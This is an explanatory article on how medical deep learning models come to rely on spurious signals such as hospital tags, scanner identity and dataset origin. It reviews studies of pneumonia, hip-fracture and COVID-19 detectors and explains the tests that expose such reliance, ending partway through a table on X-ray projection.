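# Detecting Reliance on Unknown Spurious Signals in Medical Deep Learning Before Deployment

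## What a spurious signal is and why an ordinary test misses it

Medical deep learning uses neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, to predict something about a patient from an image or a health record. Developers train a network by running thousands of past cases through it, each with a label such as "diseased" or "healthy", and adjusting the numbers until the predictions agree with the labels. The network can reach that agreement by using signs of the disease, or by using something that merely accompanied the disease in those cases, such as a mark that one hospital puts on its films. A network that relies on such a mark scores well on further cases from the same source but fails on patients who have the disease without the mark or the mark without the disease.

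For example, some pictures in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's public archive, which many researchers use to train skin cancer classifiers, show an elliptical coloured patch (a colour calibration chart) near the lesion. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, retrieved 21,804 pictures from the archive. Patches appeared in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign pictures (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The team trained a standard image classifier on the pictures, then pasted patches into photographs of cancers. The classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of the cancers as benign with the patches than without them. The team had discarded pictures in which a pasted patch covered part of the lesion, so hidden tissue does not explain the change. Measuring accuracy on unaltered pictures from the same archive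 would not have revealed this problem, because there the patches appear only beside benign lesions.

### The terms

A *spurious signal* is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the condition. This definition follows Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In their example, a hospital tag on a hand X-ray may predict the patient's age but has no clinical bearing on it. They add that deciding what counts as spurious takes domain expertise, so a statistic computed from the data alone is not enough.

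A model *relies* on a signal if changing only that signal changes its predictions. A spurious signal can therefore be present in the training data without the model relying on it, and pasting in the patches tests for reliance directly. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned in training, that uses a spurious signal in place of the intended evidence.

A *confounder* is a factor linked to both the input and the label. If one hospital admits sicker patients and also stamps its films, the hospital is the confounder, and the stamp is the spurious signal it leaves in the image. The field uses these terms more loosely. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that researchers describe the same phenomenon as shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders or "Clever Hans" behaviour.

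Developers usually evaluate a model with an *internal test*, which scores it on cases set aside at random before training. *External validation* uses cases from a hospital or other source that contributed nothing to the training data. The usual scores for both are sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Both depend on how high the developers set the threshold for an alarm. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is independent of that threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

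### A worked example

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 of which show a disease. A small tag appears on 450 of the diseased films and 50 of the healthy ones, and the model learns to use only the tag, calling every tagged film diseased and every untagged film healthy. On held-out films with the same proportions, it correctly classifies 90% of the diseased films and 90% of the healthy ones. Two other hospitals then install it. At the one that never tags its films, the model calls every film healthy, and at the one that tags all of them, it calls every film diseased.

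| Films | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC (ties count as half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out films from the original source | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Hospital that tags no film | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Hospital that tags every film | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

The model misses every diseased patient at the hospital without tags and flags every healthy patient at the hospital that tags everything. Accuracy alone can hide even these failures. If one in ten patients at the untagged hospital has the disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy as in the internal test.

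The internal test misses the signal because a random split puts the same mixture of tags and disease into both the training and test data, so whatever helped in training helps again in the test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with that arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. At least three rules would have passed the internal test: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. These rules can only be told apart using pictures on which they give different answers.

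### Why training produces shortcuts

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A common loss is the sum, over the training cases, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This sum doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence came from, so the network can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label.

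In some datasets, the best available strategy uses the shortcut. Suppose the lungs in the example above are as informative as the tag. A model that reads only the lungs then also gets 90% of the diseased and 90% of the healthy films right, with errors unrelated to the tag, and has the same internal scores as the tag reader. A model that combines both sources, ranking a film highest when both point to disease and lowest when neither does, reaches an AUROC of 0.97, so anyone who selects by internal score will choose it over the model that reads only the lungs. At the hospital without tags, its AUROC drops to 0.90, and if the developers set its threshold to require both signs, it flags no films. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, in which the spurious feature carries real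 information within the training data, so a model that ignores it cannot get the best score.

But networks also take shortcuts when the intended evidence would have been enough on its own. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which every feature predicted the label equally well, yet the networks relied only on the simplest one. This held for several network designs, on synthetic data and on images. For medical images, Boland et al. (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, found that the visual complexity of a shortcut correlates with how much a model relies on it. A tag or a coloured patch is much simpler to detect than a faint shadow in lung tissue.

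Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this tendency into a quantitative prediction. They treat training as a search for the shortest complete description of the labels. On their account a network ends up with the rule *p* that has the lowest total cost

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule itself, N is the number of training cases, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per case that the rule costs because its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. L(p) stays fixed as the data grow, while N × D(p) rises in proportion to them. With few cases, then, a crude but short rule wins. A longer and more accurate rule takes over once the savings per case have paid for its length.

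If the tag rule is wrong on 10% of labels, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per film, or 469 bits over 1,000 films. A rule for reading the lungs that predicted every label perfectly would give a shorter total description only if describing it took fewer than 469 bits more than describing the tag rule, which is very little for a rule about the appearance of diseased tissue. With 100,000 films, the limit rises to about 46,900 bits.

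The same theory explains why more data may not solve the problem. If the images contain complicated traces of their origin, learning those too becomes worthwhile once the dataset is large enough. The most efficient rule is then to infer which source an image came from and apply the associations that hold at that source, which fails for any source the network has not seen. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that a network learns the intended rule only when the dataset is neither too small nor too large. They tested this on handwritten digits with added label-related colours and source-specific watermarks, and the networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. Handwritten digits are very different from X-rays, but Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. They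 also observe that datasets larger by orders of magnitude still contain shortcut opportunities, because collecting more cases in the same way reproduces the same biases.

The number of cases matters, and so does how strongly the signal is associated with the label. Müller and Berens varied that strength in their benchmark and found that reliance on the shortcut depended on the degree of confounding in the training data. One of the benchmark's tasks was detecting fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the confounder.

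### Many models with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues showed that models trained on the same dataset often learn different shortcuts. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Chance differences in training then determine which model developers get, and the internal test cannot distinguish between the possible models. Even a careful study of the data may therefore not tell developers what their model has learned.

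Their simplest illustration comes from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 5 infectious days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.2 with 10 infectious days. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well. In the team's simulation, two parameter pairs that fit the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

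Deep networks have far more parameters, so the ambiguity is larger. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random numbers that initialised the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were similar on the standard test of 3,712 images but varied significantly more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies gave closely matching risk estimates on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones on the new type.

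The same team then examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from hospital records. It trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients, and all of them scored within a narrow range on the ordinary test. The team wanted to know how much each version relied on hospital routines rather than the patient's condition. Staff take most blood samples in the morning and order extra ones at other hours for patients who worry them, so the timing of a test predicts kidney injury whatever its result. The researchers shifted the recorded times and deleted the blood tests that have no direct role in diagnosing the condition. Performance fell, much more for some versions than for others. After these changes, two versions that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, each reversed many of their decisions, mostly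 for different patients and at different times.

The researchers acknowledge that timing is not a clear-cut spurious signal, because kidney function does vary somewhat over the day. But the models did not need it to score well, since a version trained without any time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test in a preliminary experiment. Because the scores were equal, they gave developers no reason to prefer the version that did not rely on timing.

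### Known and unknown signals

A suspected signal is fairly easy to test for. In the X-ray example, a developer who suspects the tag can sort the held-out films by it and score each group separately. The tag reader misses all 50 diseased films without a tag and flags all 50 healthy films with one, so its sensitivity is zero on untagged films and its specificity is zero on tagged films. This check needs only the internal test data and a record of which films have tags. The developer can also paste a tag onto an untagged film, or erase one, and see whether the prediction changes. Remedies also tend to require knowing the signal. For example, Müller and Berens tested rebalancing, which repeats the rarer combinations of disease and confounder in training to weaken the link between them, and this requires the value of the confounder for every case.

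An *unknown spurious signal* is one that the people checking the model have neither thought of nor been told about. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis that relies on a hospital tag. She has no reason to sort the films by tag or erase the tags. Before she can run any of the tests above, she has to find the signal among all the features in an X-ray, and some signals are much harder to see than a tag. One of the signals that Adebayo and colleagues planted in their experiments was a slight blur in the background.

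A developer might respond by compiling a long list of signals that have caused trouble elsewhere and testing them all. This is worth doing because it will catch repeats of old failures, but a clean result covers only the signals on the list. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, where they call a model "normal" if they ruled out reliance on the three signals they tested.

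Passing many such tests also doesn't make a model likely to pass the next one. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a classifier of everyday photographs, again with different random seeds, and tested them on pictures with artificial defects. A copy's accuracy under one defect, such as pixelation, gave little indication of its accuracy under another, such as blur. This evidence comes from ordinary photographs and language tasks, so its strength in medicine is uncertain, but I know of no reason to expect one test to predict another better with medical images.

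The results also apply only to the trained model that was tested. A new random seed can change which signals a network relies on, so a retrained version needs its own tests even if the data and code are the same.

Developers increasingly take a large model that someone else trained on a broad collection of images and adapt it to their own task. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, warns that a shortcut in such a model can pass into many clinical tools built on it. The people who check those tools may never have seen the data from which the model learned the shortcut.

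### The argument for checking before deployment

Searching for unknown spurious signals takes time and money, and a hospital could instead install the model, monitor its performance and fix any problems it finds. The argument for searching first has three premises, and each could be false in a given case.

Ordinary tests cannot reliably distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Internal tests miss the shortcut because developers draw the test cases from the same source as the training data, so the signal is linked to the disease in both. External validation is a stronger check, but it exposes a shortcut only if that link is weaker at the new hospital. If the new hospital also tags most of its sick patients, a model that relies on the tag will pass there too.

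For the shortcut to cause harm, the correlation must also break in clinical use. D'Amour and colleagues say that the kidney model's reliance on the pattern of blood tests may or may not cause trouble, depending on how stable that pattern is where the model runs. A shortcut can work for years at the hospital that supplied the training data, then fail when the hospital buys a new scanner or changes its routine.

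The remaining premise is that the errors reach patients before anyone sees a pattern in them. This depends partly on clinicians, who might notice bad advice and overrule it, and partly on the kind of error. False alarms come to light fairly soon, when follow-up tests find nothing. A patient whose disease was missed seems healthy until the symptoms get worse, and may then go to another clinic. A doctor who sees one such patient has little reason to ask whether the film had a tag.

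## Pneumonia and hip-fracture detectors that used the hospital and the scanner

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector trained on one hospital's X-rays works on another's. They knew of no earlier study that had checked this for deep learning in radiology. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from three American institutions: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals run with Indiana University.

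At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai films from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

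The team trained the same type of network on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films, and on both together. It kept all the Indiana films for external validation. These are the AUROCs on films that the networks had not seen:

| Trained on | NIH test films | Mount Sinai test films | Both sets pooled | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 at home; 0.717 at NIH | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
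| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop. For the Mount Sinai model, the 95% confidence interval there ran from 0.674 to 0.838.

The jointly trained model had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled films, far above its AUROC at either of the two hospitals that supplied them. Compared with training on each hospital's films alone, joint training raised the AUROC only from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and slightly lowered it at the NIH.

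### How knowing the hospital raises the AUROC

The team trained a network to identify the hospital each film came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test films, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark left or right. Hiding the token would not have removed the signal, because when the team divided NIH films into 49 regions, each of about 36 regions on average was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

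The AUROC compares diseased films with healthy ones in pairs, and in a pooled test many pairs contain films from two hospitals. If the test films had the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about 92% of the diseased films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the healthy ones from the NIH. The pairs then divide like this:

| Diseased film from | Healthy film from | Share of pairs | Correct if ranked by hospital only | Correct if ranked by hospital, then by lungs |
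|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 50% (ties) | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% (ties) | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **AUROC** | | | **0.857** | **0.929** |

A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film therefore reaches about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on the actual test films. In the last column, the order between hospitals is the same, but films within each hospital are ranked as accurately as the jointly trained model ranked them. This gives 0.929, almost exactly the model's 0.931. The extra points come from comparing patients at different hospitals, which a doctor at either hospital never has to do.

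This calculation doesn't prove that the model used signs of which hospital a film came from. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so their lungs may have looked worse. The model trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that NIH films are usually free of pneumonia, yet it also scored higher on the pooled films (0.862) than on films from either hospital alone.

### Varying the pneumonia rates on purpose

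To separate these explanations, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The sets differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The team trained a network on each set and tested it on new films from the two hospitals and on the Indiana films.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
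|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal test score rose as the two hospitals' pneumonia rates moved apart, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. Sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai cannot explain the rise when most of the cases came from the NIH. The networks must have used something that distinguished the hospitals, and this raised their internal scores.

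The evidence that this also made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. The AUROC there fell from 0.732 with equal rates to 0.641 with the most unequal rates, but the confidence intervals overlap, again because there were so few cases. In the first experiment, the jointly trained model had the highest Indiana score of the three, so its badly misleading internal score doesn't make it a worse model than the other two.

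The misleading score would have mattered to a hospital that wanted to screen patients with the model. The team set the alarm threshold separately for each test set so that the model detected about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the jointly trained model correctly classified 71% of the healthy films as negative in the pooled test set, but only 23% in Indiana. A hospital there that expected 29 false alarms per 100 healthy patients would have had 77.

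Developers could have found much of this problem before release, without any outside data, by scoring the model separately on each hospital's films in the pooled test set. At the same 95% sensitivity, the model correctly classified as negative only 45% of healthy films at Mount Sinai and 23% at the NIH.

That check cannot find a signal that varies within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test films came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The team later discovered, only by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. The study did not test whether the pneumonia models relied on the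 department, but a model built for Mount Sinai alone could have done so and still passed an internal test, or an external test at a hospital with similar routines.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) then studied such signals within a single health system. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs of 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, taken on 12 scanners from four manufacturers. About 3% of the radiographs had a fracture label.

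For each film, the team also gathered five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 *hospital-process variables*, which describe how the hospital handled the examination. These included the scanner model, the department, the technician, the day of the week, the priority of the order and the time before a radiologist read the film.

The team then tried to predict fracture and each of the 19 variables from the image alone, and did better than chance on all of them. It predicted the scanner model much more reliably than fracture, with AUROCs of 1.00 and 0.78. The AUROC was 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

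Most of these variables were also linked to fracture. A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture may mark the order as urgent or send the patient to a particular department, which has its own scanner. The hospital-process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

### How a matched test set works

The image model might have detected fractures directly or inferred them from the scanner and the other variables. A *matched test set* can help tell these apart. It keeps the diseased cases but selects healthy cases that resemble them in every other recorded respect.

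Suppose 80 of 100 fracture films come from scanner A and 20 from scanner B, while 200 of 1,000 healthy films come from A and 800 from B. A model that recognises only the scanner and gives every film from A a higher score has an AUROC of 0.80. If we keep all the fracture films but choose only 100 healthy ones, 80 from A and 20 from B, the scanner no longer predicts fracture and the model's AUROC falls to 0.50. A model that detects the fracture keeps its AUROC if the selected healthy films are no harder to judge than the rest.

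Two patients rarely match exactly on many variables, so Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's method, which combines the differences between two patients across all the variables, numerical or categorical, into one number. For each of the 207 fracture films in the test data, they picked the most similar healthy film they had not already used. They repeated this with longer and longer lists of variables, without retraining the model.

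| How the team chose the healthy films | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The researchers concluded that it had been using the associated variables to predict fracture, but the table does not show how much each variable contributed. Matching on patient traits also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners, so some of the fall to 0.67 may be due to the scanner.

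A sound detector might also lose accuracy after matching, because matched healthy patients are older and more of them have had a fall, which could make them harder to judge. The team partly addressed this by running the same kind of test on another hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched healthy films. Matching therefore doesn't greatly lower every detector's score, though the Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on.

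The two models also differed in ways that may explain the results. The Adelaide system first located the hip joint, cropped the film around it and examined the crop at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the whole film to 299 × 299 pixels. They used a network already trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between films, and fitted a simple statistical model to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten numbers. These steps probably removed much of a fracture's fine detail before the model was fitted, and the team had only 572 fracture films to fit it on. Their study is therefore better evidence for the value of matched tests than for how often a fully trained fracture detector relies on the scanner.

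### Why matching needs recorded variables

Matching works only on recorded variables. If the hospital had recorded only age and sex, the team would have measured an AUROC of 0.76 and seen no sign of a problem. The researchers note that the largest public radiology datasets lacked scanner settings and hospital-process variables, so nobody could have run the full test on them.

Even in this study, the team had to fill in missing values, for example by estimating body mass index from other variables. Wrong estimates leave the groups imperfectly matched. An unrecorded signal also remains in the test unless it correlates with one of the matched variables. Tests that remove the bone from the image and check whether the model still predicts fractures do not need such records.

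Matching can still expose a signal that developers have not specifically suspected, because they can match on every column in the database without knowing which one matters. Running the full test before release would have shown them that this model's fracture predictions depended on something other than the fracture, but they would then have had to find out what it was.

A model with a good matched score can still have other faults. Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model* describes an audit of a femoral-fracture detector that had performed exceptionally well in external validation but made troubling errors on patients with unusual anatomy.

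### Combining the model with a clinician's knowledge

A radiologist who uses a fracture detector usually knows the patient's age and whether the patient has fallen. If the model has already inferred some of this from the film, the radiologist may count the same evidence twice.

Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. The probability after a fall is then about 11%. A model whose score reflects only signs of a recent fall also multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who already knows about the fall but treats the score as new evidence multiplies by four again and arrives at 33%, although the film has provided no information beyond the fall.

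Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with *naive Bayes*, which combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. They argue that a clinician who doesn't know how a model works would have to reason in much the same way. Patient traits alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the image model's prediction by naive Bayes raised this to 0.84, and a single model trained on both the image and the traits reached 0.86. Adding hospital-process variables raised the three figures to 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91.

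So the image model still helped, but less than it could have. The small gap may understate the problem, because the AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked by predicted risk. If double counting made every probability too extreme but left the ranking unchanged, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor deciding whether to order an MRI would see the wrong risk. The simulation involved no real clinicians, who might weigh the model's advice differently.

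The researchers are less concerned about a model that acts entirely on its own. They argue that it can benefit from patient and process variables whether or not anyone knows it uses them. This seems too relaxed for process variables, whose link with fracture may not last. For models that advise a clinician, the researchers suggest openly combining the image with recorded variables, so that the clinician can see how much each contributes and adjust for it.

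### What later work found about site signals

Both studies used networks that are small by today's standards, but newer and larger ones still detect the source of an image. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to tell four large public X-ray collections apart, and it had an overall sensitivity of 98.5%.

The same problem affects *foundation models* in pathology, large networks that other developers adapt to their own tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a measure that takes the 50 images a model represents as most similar to a given one and compares the influence of cancer type on these neighbours with that of the medical centre. Only one of the ten models studied scored above 1, meaning that cancer type had the stronger influence.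 *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of those ten models. It also cites a later comparison of 20 models in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust.

Cleaning the images first does not reliably remove the signal. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* found that networks could still identify the hospital that submitted a tissue sample after standard colour correction. In brain scans from 41 sites, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* reported 85% accuracy at identifying the site both before and after intensity correction. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* used a more elaborate correction, which lowered accuracy at predicting the scanner site from 92%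 to between 61% and 77%, averaged equally over the sites.

A developer can run this kind of check with little extra work. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) kept the network and image preparation of a breast-screening model and changed only the labels, from normal or abnormal to the dataset each image came from. A high score shows that the images contain a signal of their origin, but it doesn't show that a disease model relies on that signal.

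*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its disease models carried enough information to distinguish hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the training data. A model trained at only one hospital cannot have learned that another has more disease, so it must have picked up this information without using it as a clue to how common disease is at each hospital.

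Poor results at a new hospital don't prove that a model relied on a shortcut either. Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 on a Spanish collection, and its average AUROC was 0.944 on that collection, 0.814 on the NIH's films and 0.646 on Stanford's. But when two radiologists each reviewed 120 Stanford films, they agreed with only about half of the labels. Wrong labels may therefore explain some of the apparent failure, and they also complicate the comparison between Mount Sinai and the other hospitals in the 2018 study.

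Compton and colleagues trained models on one hospital's chest X-rays, with and without X-rays from a second hospital, and tested them on patients from both. They measured accuracy separately for diseased and healthy patients at each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four results. Adding the second hospital's X-rays reduced this lowest accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

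If a model uses the hospital as a shortcut, it should improve on diseased patients at the hospital with more disease and on healthy patients at the other hospital, and get worse on everyone else. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 cases. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one.

Removing healthy films until both hospitals had the same disease rate improved the worst result in 45 of the 47 cases. But in 12 of those 45, training on the balanced set still did no better than training on one hospital alone. Balancing also discards data, and it lowered the worst result in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital had helped.

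## COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source of the X-ray

Developers can balance disease rates between hospitals only if each hospital supplies films of both diseased and healthy patients. Many of the datasets used for the COVID-19 detectors of 2020 did not meet this requirement. Few films of the new disease existed, so researchers took their COVID-19 films from one collection and their negative films from an older one.

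GitHub-COVID, a popular source of positive films, gathered images from figures in scientific papers and from websites. For negative films, some teams used X-rays of children aged one to five with pneumonia. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) points out that the COVID-19 patients in those studies were over 40 on average, so a network could get the labels right from the size of the rib cage. Developers could not always have known about this age difference. *Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues) found that only 43% of the datasets reviewed reported age, and that some included old X-rays of children without acknowledgement.

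*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes taking all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another as near worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the label perfectly. A rule that recognised only the collection would have an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.861 for a rule that recognised only the hospital in the earlier pneumonia study.

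The usual checks and remedies also fail. A developer cannot score the model separately on each collection, because calculating an AUROC requires both diseased and healthy films. Rebalancing cannot help either, because the COVID-19 collection has no healthy films to repeat. Another common remedy is to train the network to discard information about the source, but here that would also discard information about the disease.

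### How much performance the detectors lost elsewhere

DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. The *merged dataset* imitated the datasets used for the popular detectors, combining 408 X-rays from GitHub-COVID with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The *Valencia dataset* was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays came from the same region of Spain, and the same research team had published both collections.

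The researchers trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network that several published detectors had used, on each dataset and tested it on new films from both. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC | Share of the margin above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Valencia dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 | 60% |

They describe the drop for the merged dataset as a loss of half the predictive performance. The fall from 0.992 to 0.76 fits that description if performance is measured relative to chance (0.5), because the margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26.

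The Valencia result surprised the researchers, who had expected films from one region to offer fewer shortcuts. But the positive and negative films still came from separate collections and different periods. The negative films came from one hospital and the positive ones from several.

The drop might have had other causes. Films published in papers tend to show obvious disease, whereas the Valencia patients counted as positive after a laboratory test, even if their lungs looked normal. The team therefore relabelled the Valencia films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with two simpler models, so the size of the network does not explain it.

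### What the detectors used

To find out what the networks had learned, the team first made *saliency maps*, which give each pixel of a film a score for its influence on the prediction. The method, Expected Gradients, compares the film with many reference films, in this case COVID-negative ones from the training data. The score for pixel *i* is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the film, x′ᵢ is its brightness in a reference film, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in that pixel. The method measures this response at random points on a gradual blend from the reference to the film.

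The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the markers that show left and right, as well as arrows and other annotations that appeared only in GitHub-COVID. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to assess COVID-19.

The team then trained a *CycleGAN*, a system that translates images from one group into the style of another. One network redraws COVID-negative films to look positive, and a second does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish redrawn films from real ones, while the redrawing networks learn to produce films that get classified as real. Training also penalises any difference between the original film and the result of translating it into the other style and back, which encourages the system to alter only what distinguishes the groups.

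The translated films had cloudier or clearer lungs, consistent with the presence or absence of disease. But the system also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show which features a network could use to separate the groups, but the detectors may have used different ones. The detectors reliably assigned the translated films to the new class, which suggests that the translation had altered most of the features they relied on, but doesn't show which alterations mattered.

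Editing one feature at a time tests reliance more directly. In one example, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, while the positive film's fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's probability as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative film's probability more.

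The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to touch the top of the image in positive films and sit slightly lower in negative ones. Editing a negative patient's image to move the shoulders to the top corners raised the predicted probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. That increase would not change the diagnosis at an ordinary threshold, but it confirmed that the detector relied on shoulder position, which few people would have thought to test. Janizek warned in an interview with the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, that a detector may seem to behave well on a few films and that the problems become clear only over many.

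### Why passing external validation is not proof

External validation exposed these detectors' reliance on shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that it may miss the problem in others, because some shortcuts also work at the new hospital. For example, the shoulders sat higher in the positive films of both datasets, so a network that had learned this from one dataset could use it in the other. Some of the external AUROC of 0.76 may therefore come from the patients' position.

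Hospitals can share a confounder because they share medical habits. Staff usually X-ray a patient who can stand from back to front, and a patient who is too ill to stand from front to back. This direction, the *projection*, changes how the film looks. Suppose a model recognises only the projection and calls every front-to-back film COVID-19:

| Place | COVID-19 patients too ill to stand | Other patients too ill to stand | AUROC |
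|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Second hospital | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Walk-in clinic | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |

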